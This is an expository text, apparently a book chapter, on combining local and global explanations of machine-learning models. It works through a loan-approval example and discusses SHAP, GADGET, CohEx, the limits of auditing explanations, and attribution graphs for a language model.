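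One remedy is to plot a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The loan model has two kinds of ICE curve for income, one flat and one that drops from 1 to 0. Britton points out that with many cases, the curves overlap so much that the interesting ones are hard to see. Partial dependence and ICE curves also rely on unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of this. They change a feature only slightly, for cases that already have similar values, and add up the average changes.

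Separate curves don't help if no feature has much effect on its own. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes explanations built for a fraud model at Achmea, a Dutch insurer. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and used 49 features of sick-leave policies. Most of the curves were almost flat, even for a single policy, because the prediction depended on many features together.

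### Adding up explanations of single predictions

The other way to explain a whole model is to combine attributions for many instances, as EXPLAIN and IME do by summing or averaging their scores. The table shows the Shapley values for all four kinds of loan applicant, each of which makes up a quarter of applicants. All scores are for rejection, so a negative score counts towards approval.

| Applicant | Score for income | Score for debt |
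|---|---|---|
| low income, high debt | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| low income, ordinary debt | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| income not low, high debt | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| income not low, ordinary debt | −3/8 | −3/8 |

The average score for income is 0, as if the model ignored it. This isn't a coincidence. Each score is part of a departure from the average prediction, and departures from an average cancel out over the whole population. When the features are independent, as here, the signed average is 0 for every feature of every model. (With conditional filling-in, it is 0 even when they aren't.)

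If we ignore the signs, the average size is (1/8 + 3/8 + 1/8 + 3/8)/4 = 1/4. Charts of global SHAP importance usually show this number. It reveals that income matters, but not that it counts towards rejection for half of the applicants and against it for the other half. Several other summaries are possible, and each answers a different question:

| Summary of the income scores | Result | Question |
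|---|---|---|
| signed average over everyone | 0 | Do the effects for and against rejection balance? |
| average size over everyone | 1/4 | How far does income typically move a prediction? |
| positive and negative parts, averaged separately | 1/8 and −1/8 | How much does income count for rejection, and how much against? |
| signed average over low-income applicants | 1/4 | What does a low income do to those who have one? |
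| signed average over everyone else | −1/4 | What does a better income do to those who have one? |

Robnik-Šikonja shows positive and negative contributions separately for each value of a feature, because they would otherwise cancel out. In his example, a random forest predicts which Titanic passengers survived. Sex has the strongest effect. Being male counts towards survival for some passengers and against it for others, which a single average for men would hide.

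The average size also doesn't show how a feature's effect varies between predictions. A feature with an average size of 1/4 might move every prediction by 1/4, or it might move a quarter of them by 1 and the rest not at all. For the people in that quarter, it could be the only feature that matters. Collaris and colleagues concluded that the Achmea model had several "strategies" for detecting fraud, and that averaging the effects of features loses these strategies.

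A global score also depends on the population. Income and debt both have an average size of 1/4 among the bank's past applicants. At the new branch, where 80% of applicants have a low income and half have high debt, the average sizes would be 0.16 for income and 0.10 for debt. Income would rank first at the branch even though the model treats the two features alike.

For a single group, there are at least three ways to combine results. Cavus, Stando and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, distinguish them by what gets combined. For the low-income applicants, they give three different answers:

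- We can train a new model on the group's data and explain that. If the bank had rejected all of these applicants, the new model would reject everyone and use neither feature.
- We can keep the original model and average its predictions for the group. If nobody in the group had a low income, the rejection rate would fall from 1 to 1/2.
- We can average the group's attributions. Income gets 1/4 and debt gets 0.

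The first answer, like ROAR's results, is about a different model. The second helps predict the effect of a change. The third compares the group with all the bank's applicants, and its zero for debt again comes from combining a positive and a negative score.

### Picking cases and merging rules

Averaging isn't the only way to combine local explanations. SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, shows the reader a few complete explanations instead. It works as follows:

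1. It computes a LIME explanation for each of many cases.
2. It gives each feature an overall weight, which is larger if the feature has large scores across those cases.
3. It picks the case whose explanation includes the features with the most total weight.
4. It then picks the case that adds the most weight from features not yet shown, and continues until it reaches the number of cases the reader has time for.

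*Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes the result as a global picture without redundancy. But SP-LIME picks examples to cover different features, and these may not show the different effects each feature can have. Suppose we apply its selection steps to the Shapley values above. Every applicant has a non-zero score for both features, so any one of the four is enough. If SP-LIME picked the applicant with a low income and ordinary debt, the reader would never see a case in which debt led to a rejection.

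Rules can keep the exact conditions. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes collecting the local rules for many cases and arranging them in a hierarchy by similarity. The method then searches the hierarchy for a collection that covers all the original rules, has high fidelity to the model, and contains few and short rules. GLocalX, a method of this kind, merges similar local explanations step by step into a global one.

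Suppose the bank starts with one long rule for each kind of rejected applicant. "If income is low and debt is high, reject" and "if income is low and debt is not high, reject" merge into "if income is low, reject" without any loss. Two rules, "if income is low, reject" and "if debt is high, reject", then cover every rejection. Merging these two would drop both conditions and leave "reject everyone", which would be wrong for a quarter of applicants. The score that balances fidelity against size determines when merging stops.

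*CFIRE* (2025) uses an attribution method to produce local explanations, finds sets of features that are often important together in them, and builds rules from those features alone. This ties the rules more closely to the local explanations than an ordinary surrogate's would be, but CFIRE also inherits the faults of whichever attribution method it uses. Its developers tested it on 50 accurate models per task because models that perform equally well can still work differently. They report that it handled this variation well.

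### Groups in which the model behaves alike

Britton says a regional explanation should briefly describe a group that the model treats alike and then describe how the model behaves within it. His example is a model of bicycle rentals. A global explanation might be that warm weather increases rentals, and a regional one might add that temperature matters less on weekdays.

Britton's method, VINE, groups cases whose ICE curves have similar shapes and then looks for a condition that describes each group. In the loan example, it should separate the flat income curves from those that drop, and describe the flat group as "debt is high". The explanation would then be that income makes no difference to people with high debt but decides the outcome for everyone else, a difference that the average curve hid.

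Britton tested VINE by checking how well an algorithm could predict the model's output from the information in VINE's charts. VINE beat partial dependence plots on several data sets. The test measures how much information the charts contain, but people may not take all of it in.

A weakness of VINE is that it forms groups before describing them, so a group may not fit any simple condition. Two applicants with little in common can have similar curves for unrelated reasons.

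### Splitting where the effects differ

GADGET, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, avoids this by considering only groups that a simple condition can define. It builds a decision tree as follows:

1. The user chooses the features to explain and the features that may define the groups.
2. For each case, GADGET computes the local effect of each feature to explain. This can be an ICE curve, shifted so that its average is zero, or the equivalent for ALE or Shapley values.
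3. For each feature, it measures how much the local effects vary within a group:

variation = sum over feature values and cases of (local effect − group's average effect)²

4. It tries every possible split, such as "age is at most 32", and keeps the one that leaves the least variation in the two new groups together.
5. It repeats the process within each group until the improvements become too small or the tree reaches a size limit.

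In the loan model, the shifted ICE curve for income has the values 0 and 0 for an applicant with high debt, and 1/2 and −1/2 for one with ordinary debt. The average curve has the values 1/4 and −1/4. Each applicant's curve differs from the average by 1/4 at both income values, so the variation is 2 × (1/4)² = 1/8 per applicant. Splitting the applicants by debt reduces the variation to 0, because everyone in each group has the same curve.

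Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET can always remove the variation completely if the user lets it split on all the features involved, though this may take a great many groups. With small trees, it removed most of the variation:

| Task | Groups | Variation removed |
|---|---|---|
| simulated outcome with opposite effects | 2 | 99% |
| bicycle rentals | 2 | 88% |
| risk of violent reoffending | 4 | 86% |
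| spam detection | 5 | 67% |

The bicycle model needed only one split, into working days and other days. On working days, rentals peaked at rush hour and fell around noon and in the afternoon, while other days showed the opposite pattern.

For reoffending, the researchers used COMPAS data on 3,373 defendants and split them into four groups by age and number of prior crimes. The average effects of ethnicity and gender were slight, but the effects were much larger in two groups, defendants over 32 with more prior crimes and those under 32 with fewer. An auditor who saw only the averages might have missed this. The researchers trained their own model on COMPAS risk categories, so the result doesn't show how the commercial COMPAS system works.

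The spam model had 57 features, too many for people to inspect one by one. Herbinger and colleagues first discarded features whose local effects hardly varied. They then retrained the model on shuffled outcomes to see how much variation arises by chance, and kept the 12 features whose effects varied more than that.

Correlated features can mislead GADGET, as they can other methods. In 30 runs of a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the version based on ICE curves made the correct first split for a neural network 70% of the time, while the version based on ALE did so every time. Herbinger and colleagues add that GADGET works best when the model's behaviour doesn't change too often between small regions, and that two models trained for the same task may give different groups.

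### Recomputing explanations within a group

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, point out a problem with forming groups from ready-made attributions. LIME and SHAP both use cases outside the group, so two models that behave identically within it can get different explanations. CohEx therefore recomputes the attributions each time the groups change:

1. It picks a few cases at random as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest one.
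2. It recomputes each case's attribution using only the cases in the same group, and averages the results.
3. It forms new groups by supervised clustering, adding or removing centres so that the cases near each centre have similar attributions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop improving.
5. It starts again from other random centres several times and keeps the best result.

Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three other methods on bicycle rental data, using SHAP attributions and about four groups per method. One of the three was a SHAP version of REPID, an earlier tree-based method that led to GADGET. The first column of results shows how far individual attributions were from their group's average. The second shows how much a group's explanation changed when the model's output was made partly random outside the group. The third shows how similar the groups were when the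 method ran again on the same data, where 100% means identical and 0% is what chance would produce.

| Method | Error within groups (lower is better) | Effect of outside cases (lower is better) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| supervised clustering without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx was much less sensitive to outside cases, as its designers intended. But its groups changed considerably from one run to the next, and on images of handwritten digits the runs agreed only 33% of the time. A bank would struggle to justify telling an applicant that she belongs to one group today and another tomorrow. Meng and colleagues list this instability as a limitation, along with the time CohEx needs for complex tasks.

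The error can also be lower because there is less to explain. In the loan example, everyone with a low income gets rejected. If we compute Shapley values using only this group, there is nothing left to explain, so both features get 0 and the error within the group is also 0. Recomputed values show what distinguishes the members of a group from each other, so the reason they all share appears only in the description of the group. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused would need that description more than the scores.

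There is a similar choice when GADGET uses Shapley values, which can be recomputed after each split or left unchanged. In one simulation with effects that depended on several features at once, GADGET made the correct second round of splits in 87% of runs with recomputing and 10% without. Recomputing therefore helps to find the groups, even if the resulting scores need careful reading.

Explanations of what to change can also range from local to global. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024) search for a set of changes and assign each case to one of them. The explanations are local when there are as many changes as cases, and global when there is a single change for everyone. A penalty on the number of changes produces groups in between.

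A single instruction to raise income and reduce debt would work for every rejected loan applicant, but two-thirds of them need to do only one of these. Giving each kind of applicant a separate instruction lowers the average number of changes from 2 to 4/3. On handwritten digits, the global version of Furman and colleagues' method produced the desired prediction every time, compared with 30% of the time for a rival method, GLANCE. But it made larger changes than GLANCE, with an average distance of 17.1 against 11.2.

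### What users do with local and global explanations

User studies have had mixed results on whether global explanations help people who already have local ones. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), global explanations improved understanding in some studies, and in one they also increased trust while keeping people from trusting the model too much. In others they added to people's workload without improving their performance.

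The survey connects this to the task. Global explanations helped when people had to decide whether they agreed with a prediction based on data such as a defendant's record, but made no difference when people could check the prediction by reading a text. A loan officer's work is more like the first kind, since a number in an application doesn't show by itself why it should lead to a rejection. However, the pattern comes from comparing separate studies, which probably differed in other ways too.

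Local explanations seem more useful than global ones for understanding one decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, experts rated on a five-point scale how well they understood a decision. Some found global SHAP completely unhelpful. Most found local SHAP helpful to some degree, though they still had questions. Opinions differed most about local rules, which some experts found very helpful and others not helpful at all. These ratings measure how well the experts felt they understood the decision, which may differ from what they could have predicted about the model.

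*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gave people both local and global images. Participants placed more trust in the model that was in fact more certain, and they relied on the two kinds of image about equally. Some used only the local images and others only the global one, so offering both may help because people differ in which they find clearer.

Local explanations can also mislead people who apply them too widely. An applicant with a low income and ordinary debt has scores of 3/8 for income and −1/8 for debt, and might conclude that income matters three times as much as debt to this model. For an applicant with high debt and a better income, the reverse is true. Collaris and colleagues warned that fraud experts might make this kind of mistake. The five experts who saw their explanations trusted them readily and didn't question them, even when the researchers encouraged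 questions.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses this problem with a conversational guide that corrects people when they read more into an explanation than it supports. The study had 316 participants and used local feature importance and ICE curves to explain predictions about credit applications. About 71% said they had at most "some knowledge" of AI, so the participants were probably more like loan applicants than like the data scientists who usually see such charts.

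## Where the three criteria conflict

For the applicant with a low income and high debt, a search for the precise rule that covers the most people will select "if income is low, the model rejects" over the rule with both conditions, because it is just as precise and covers twice as many people. But that rule leaves out her debt, which mattered as much as her income.

Part of this conflict comes from joining the conditions with "and". The rule "If income is low or debt is high, the model rejects" includes both conditions and covers three-quarters of applicants with a precision of 1. Two separate rules, one for each condition, would cover the same applicants with the same precision. Anchors returns neither of these explanations because it searches for a single rule whose conditions must all hold.

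The rest of the conflict would remain under any explanation method. Income and debt mattered equally for the applicant with both problems, but a low income alone explains the rejection of someone with ordinary debt. One explanation can list the conditions for both people, but it can't rank the features correctly for both. How many cases a ranking can cover depends on the model. If the model just adds up weighted features, the same weights apply to everyone, but the feature that contributed most will still differ from person to person.

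Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods, treat importance and representativeness as two parts of the context that readers need. They also point out that the order of the conditions in a rule rarely shows their importance. If the bank's letter lists income before debt, the applicant may take income for the main reason when the order means nothing. (Importance also conflicts with novelty, because many scores rely on predictions for unrealistic applicants.)

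### A group that no rule explains

Coverage rewards explanations of common cases, so it can leave out people who are unusual. Suppose 1,000 people have applied for loans, with 250 in each of the four income and debt groups. The model now also rejects anyone without a credit history. There are 20 such people, all with ordinary incomes and ordinary debts. The bank wants to publish three rules with a precision of at least 0.9, and these are the candidates:

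| Rule | Applicants covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| if income is low, reject | 500 | 1 |
| if debt is high, reject | 500 | 1 |
| if income is not low and debt is not high, approve | 250 | 0.92 |
| if there is no credit history, reject | 20 | 1 |

If the bank chooses by coverage, it will publish the first three rules. Together they cover all 1,000 applicants and are right about 980 of them. The other 20 have no credit history, and the only published rule that covers them wrongly predicts that the model approves them. None of them could find out from the rules why the bank turned them down.

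The bank could publish the rule about credit history instead of the approval rule. Every rejected applicant would then have a correct reason, but no rule would cover the 230 approved applicants, so coverage would fall to 77%.

The problem is even worse for kinds of applicants the bank has never seen. If nobody without a credit history had ever applied, the rule about them would have zero coverage, so no search for high-coverage rules would select it.

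The bank could explain all 1,000 decisions correctly with a fourth rule and one more condition in the approval rule, so the conflict in this example comes from the limit of three rules and the decision to score them by coverage. Some limit is unavoidable for a large model, because a full list of rules would be too long to read, and a shorter list will leave out some small groups. The scoring is easier to change. Subhash and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2022 that making explanations equally faithful for different groups can make them less faithful overall, and suggested that maximising fidelity for the worst-served group may be appropriate. In the example, that would favour the rule about credit history. The share of the worst-served group with a correct rule would rise from 0% to 77%, while the share of all applicants with one would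 fall from 98% to 77%.

The bank could also explain each decision separately, so that everyone gets an explanation. Each of the 20 would then get a rule that covers 2% of applicants. But 20 cases are too few to test a rule's precision well.

Another option, proposed in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), is to give no explanation when the available one is poor. For an unfamiliar applicant, this may be better than a wrong explanation, and the missing explanation could serve as a warning. But much depends on how the system measures quality. The paper's faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero whenever either is zero. An explanation that named only income would score about zero for the applicant with both problems, because changing her income alone doesn't change the decision. A filter based on this score could therefore withhold a true reason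 from an ordinary applicant.

### Explanations that few people share

Representativeness usually makes an explanation easier to check, because more cases are available to test it on. The conflict is between checking an explanation and fitting it closely to one person. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that make this precise:

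consistency = P(another case gets the same prediction | it received the same explanation)

sufficiency = P(another case gets the same prediction | the explanation is true of it)

The difference is that an explanation can be true of people who received a different one. Suppose the bank tells the 230 approved applicants that their income is not low and their debt is not high, and tells the 20 people without a credit history that this is why it refused them. The approval explanation has a consistency of 1, because the model approved everyone who received it. But it is also true of the 20 people the model rejected, so its sufficiency is 230/250 = 0.92. For a rule, sufficiency is the same as precision. (The older list of nine properties uses "consistency" for something else.)

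Sufficiency is hard to apply to attributions because they don't specify their scope. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of treatment effects, uses both measures but reports sufficiency only for methods that can produce rules, so it doesn't test attributions for sufficiency.

To estimate consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of cases and, for each one, find the other cases that received the same explanation. They compute the share of these that also received the same prediction, then average the results. If no other case in the sample received the same explanation, the case counts as zero.

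This can give a faithful method a very low score. One method tested explains the rating of a film review by highlighting every word in it. Its true consistency is 1, since identical reviews get identical ratings, but its estimated consistency was 0 because no two reviews were the same. SHAP is also perfectly consistent in theory, because its scores add up to the prediction. On a set of census records, its estimated consistency was 0.02, because almost no two people received exactly the same scores. Rounding the scores to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, but the same rounding left it at 0 on a chess data set.

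The number of cases needed grows with the number of distinct explanations, k. For a mean squared error of at most ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ k × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

For ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, this comes to roughly 6,800 cases for each distinct explanation. The guarantee is very cautious. In an experiment on a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true score of 1, the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 cases, about two per explanation.

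Dasgupta and colleagues also show how quickly a demand for precision reduces the number of people who share an explanation. They used Anchors to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing earned at most $50,000. They ran it with two precision targets:

| Precision target | People who received the same rule | People the rule was true of | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
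| 0.5 | 2,364 | 7,438 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 53 | 1,690 | 0.98 |

The stricter target improved sufficiency by three percentage points, but the rule was true of 77% fewer people, and 98% fewer received it as their explanation.

If every case gets its own explanation, testing can become impossible. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can agree on every explanation in any finite sample, even though one scores 1 on both consistency and sufficiency and the other scores 0.5. The scores also depend on the population. When the team divided the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. A bank that opens a new branch would therefore have to test its explanations again there.

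### What an outside auditor can check

The problem is more serious if the bank has a reason to give misleading explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect this by pooling the bank's explanations to applicants. An organisation might, for example, collect and compare thousands of refusal letters.

In this setup, each explanation has a region around the applicant and a simple rule or linear model meant to match the real model within that region. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, along with the bank's decisions and explanations, but can't run the model. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate within a region, γ, and tries to estimate how many applicants have explanations with an error rate at least that high.

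To test an explanation, the auditor needs to see other people in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is 1/4, one other applicant in four is useful for testing that explanation. If λ is one in a million, the auditor needs a million applicants on average to find a single one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling the evidence from many thinly populated regions doesn't get around this. Any auditor can fail at least a third of the time with fewer than about

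constant / (ε × λ^(1 − constant × ε))

applicants, where ε is the larger of the two error margins the auditor allows. For small margins, the number is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe an auditing method that succeeds with a number of applicants proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

The lower bound has several conditions:

- The model makes yes/no decisions, and at least one feature varies continuously, as income in euros roughly does.
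- The auditor wants fairly accurate results, with error margins below 1/48 and γ below 1/3.
- The smallest region is small compared with the error margins.
- The bank's model and explanations are the worst ones for that auditor.

The last condition means auditing may be easier for the models banks actually use. But the theorem doesn't require unusual data, and it applies even to explanations as simple as "everyone in this box gets rejected". The original loan model is outside the theorem because its features are yes/no, and its explanations cover enough people to be easy to check.

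Even for simple models, the region an explanation covers can be tiny when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer for the middle sphere and the opposite answer for the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies within a ball around that point. Either the explanation is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for 10 features and one in 69 trillion for 30.

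Shapley values don't correspond to any clear region, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and an auditor has even less to test. Passing an audit also wouldn't prove much by itself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that explanations could match the model locally and still mislead people in some other way.

An auditor who sees only decisions and narrow explanations can't overcome this limit with a cleverer method. Wider explanations would help, and so might access to the model or its training data, though Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open which kinds of access would be enough. Work by Havasi and colleagues suggests that running the model on chosen inputs would help a great deal. Their test of a box needs a few hundred generated cases, even when the box contains few real people. On five data sets, their boxes were much narrower along a feature when an explanation wrongly gave that feature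 no weight. But the generated cases are spread evenly through the box, so some may be as unrealistic as the inputs used to compute many importance scores.

Even with this access, describing the full scope of an explanation gets harder as the number of features grows. On simulated data, the boxes for linear explanations contained 82% of the surrounding cluster of cases when there were two features, but only 53% when there were ten.

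### The cost to the reader

A ranking, a novelty warning and a statement of scope all make an explanation longer. With two features, they add little. The bank could write: "You were refused because your income is low and your debt is high. Either would have been enough on its own. About a quarter of our applicants have both, so your case is not unusual." These 35 words address all three criteria. But an explanation of a model with 49 features, like the Dutch insurer's fraud model, could take pages.

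Subhash and colleagues connect this to a more general tension between faithfulness and simplicity. If people can read the model itself, it can serve as its own explanation and there is no tension. Otherwise, an explanation usually has to leave something out to be readable. One response is to set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the smallest number of features that reaches it. Another is to judge a method by the whole range of explanations it can produce, from the simplest to the most faithful. Designers can also encourage people to engage with a longer explanation, although this takes more effort from the reader.

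Much of this problem would disappear if readers could ask for details when they wanted them. Sokol and Flach recommend explanations that people can adjust in this way. But a novelty warning should always appear, because someone who doesn't know their case is unusual has no reason to ask for one.

A precise statement of scope can also reveal too much. If the bank says that its rule applies to incomes below €25,000, applicants learn what figure to report. Sokol and Flach suggest giving vaguer thresholds or general directions, such as "slightly more", to limit such leaks. This protects the model but makes it harder to tell whom the explanation covers.

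### Optimising several properties at once

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) presents a method that turns faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity into penalties and searches for explanations that balance them. Robustness here means that the explanation changes little from one input to another, so the method has to choose explanations for many inputs together. This helps representativeness somewhat, because one applicant's explanation will roughly fit similar applicants.

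Robustness can also conflict with faithfulness. The most robust method would give every case the same explanation, which would be useless. A common compromise is to average the explanations of nearby cases. Subhash and colleagues cite tests in which averaging greatly reduced faithfulness, but also a proof that it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions, so the two properties don't always conflict. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines attributions in another way and evaluates the result on both.

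*Comparables XAI* (2026) explains predictions such as house prices through comparisons with similar examples and a series of adjustments. It tested the effect of requiring simpler explanations, for example ones with fewer or more even adjustments. Each requirement reduced faithfulness somewhat, but moderate settings sometimes made the explanations much simpler with little loss. This suggests that some current explanations are more complicated than they need to be.

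None of these three methods optimises novelty or coverage, so their results don't show how easily a method could satisfy the criteria discussed here. There is no obvious technical reason to leave novelty and coverage out. For example, if the designers had a good measure of novelty, the search could penalise explaining an unfamiliar case without a warning.

Optimisation also can't determine how much each property should count. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which uses rules to explain a search for good settings, produces a Pareto front, a set of options where none can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. It reports that this balanced the measures more easily than combining them into one score, but took longer. In the credit history example, both sets of three rules would be on such a front, one because it covers everyone and the other because it is never wrong,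 so the bank would still have to choose between them.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) creates explanations optimised for particular properties to find out which properties help with which task.

### Which criterion should lead

The table shows how well four types of explanation meet the three criteria without a separate ranking, warning or statement of scope. The global summary is a chart of each feature's average importance, and the prototype explanation is like PIP-Net's.

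| Explanation | Importance | Novelty | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain rule | poor: no ranking of conditions | poor: reads the same for an extreme case | good: anyone can check whom it covers |
| Shapley attribution | good, if a fair share is what the reader wants | poor: no warning | poor: one prediction |
| global summary | fair: right on average, possibly wrong for this case | poor: the same for every case | good: the whole model |
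| prototype explanation | good: shows what each part added | fair: can abstain, but misses new combinations of familiar parts | fair: the weights apply to every image, the matches only to this one |

For a refused applicant, importance should come first, meaning what would have to change for her to be accepted. Even the Shapley attribution doesn't show that she would have to fix both problems. Novelty should come second, since an unusual case gives her grounds to ask for a person to review the decision. How many other people the explanation covers matters less to her. Sokol and Flach cite research by Kulesza and colleagues that favours explanations with wider coverage over ones that match the model more exactly, but they add that the right choice depends on the application. The more exact explanation would serve this applicant better than the wider rule.

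The choice is less clear for a developer looking for faults. Novelty should probably come first, because ordinary tests use familiar cases and can miss faults in unfamiliar ones. A developer can also tolerate some false alarms. Subhash and colleagues make a similar point about a scientist looking for new protein interactions, who would rather discard false leads than miss real ones. But a novelty warning won't reveal a fault that the model learned from its training data, such as recognising birds by the sky behind them. Finding that kind of fault requires knowing which features mattered.

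An auditor should give representativeness the most weight, because auditors usually want to know how a model treats many people, and explanations that cover few people are the hardest to check from outside. But high average coverage can hide poor coverage of a group like the 20 applicants without a credit history. The auditor should therefore also ask for results for the group with the lowest coverage, and for permission to run the model on cases the auditor chooses.

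## Applying the criteria to explanations of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. One way to explain a prediction is to rank the words in the prompt by importance. To find out what happens inside the model, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the output.

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a language model because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns called internal features. Only a few of these features are active at once. Nobody defines them in advance, so someone has to work out what each one means.

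A feature description is a short text about what an internal feature responds to, such as "Texas". An attribution graph traces how internal features led from a prompt to one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skips Texas also contributes.

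### Cutting a graph down to what mattered

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the same team builds these graphs:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the layers that process each token separately.
2. For one prompt, they hold the model's attention patterns fixed. These control how information moves between tokens.
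3. They add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model.
4. They connect the active features. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature times a fixed weight.
5. They calculate how much each node influences the output and remove the least influential ones.

To calculate influence, they ignore the signs of the connections and scale those leading into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the connections along each path to the output and add up the results.

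Suppose a language model reads the application from the woman with a low income and high debt and answers "reject". An internal feature for risky borrowers supplies 80% of the input to that answer, and a feature for low income supplies the other 20% directly. The risky-borrower feature gets half of its input from the low-income feature and half from a feature for high debt.

| Internal feature | Influence on "reject" |
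|---|---|
| risky borrower | 0.8 |
| low income | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| high debt | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The default rule goes down this list and keeps nodes as long as their combined share of the influence is at most 80%. The first two nodes have 1.4/1.8 = 78% of the influence, so the rule would drop high debt, and the graph would trace the rejection to low income alone. Real graphs have far more nodes, so losing one usually matters less. But the rule could also drop many features that each have a small influence, even if they matter a lot together.

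With the default settings, pruning typically removes about 90% of nodes and 99.8% of connections. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness here is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from pruned nodes or error nodes.

| Influence threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
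|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 points of completeness, while going from 137 to 236 adds only four.

The simplified diagrams that most readers see are even smaller, because the researchers group related features by hand and leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to the diagrams.

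Influence describes the replacement model, so the team checked it against the real model by switching features off. Across 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted its effect on the output better than its direct connections did, and both predicted it better than the strength of its activation. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A list describing the most active features would therefore be a poor guide to which features mattered to the output, even if every description were accurate.

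The Dallas graph also passed a more specific test. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is fairly strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because the graph predicted both the change and the new answer.

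Successful interventions are not all equally informative. Tests of direct connections are almost certain to succeed, because the intervention uses the same fixed weights as the graph. A more informative test is whether the predicted later effects also occur. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model responded much like the real model one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

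The interventions can also be unnaturally strong. An internal feature's activation is normally zero or above, but the team often had to push it to a negative multiple of its original value before the output changed. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only in part. Pushing a feature that far may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, a problem similar to that of importance scores that rely on unrealistic loan applicants. Switching a feature off is less extreme but, like other deletion tests, it can miss redundant causes. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a mechanism can be important without being necessary.

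The graph sometimes leaves out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs.

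### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph is a local explanation, since it covers one token of one response. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The examples they published are successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample. The Dallas graph therefore shows that the model can reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

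Failure to find a mechanism is also hard to interpret. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that in about half of the rhyming poems examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before it began the line that would end with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder used to identify features may have had none for the planned word.

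A graph's exact match with the model's output can mislead readers about how well the replacement works in general, because the error nodes correct the replacement's errors on that prompt only. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. This test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but it also excluded tokens that the original got wrong.

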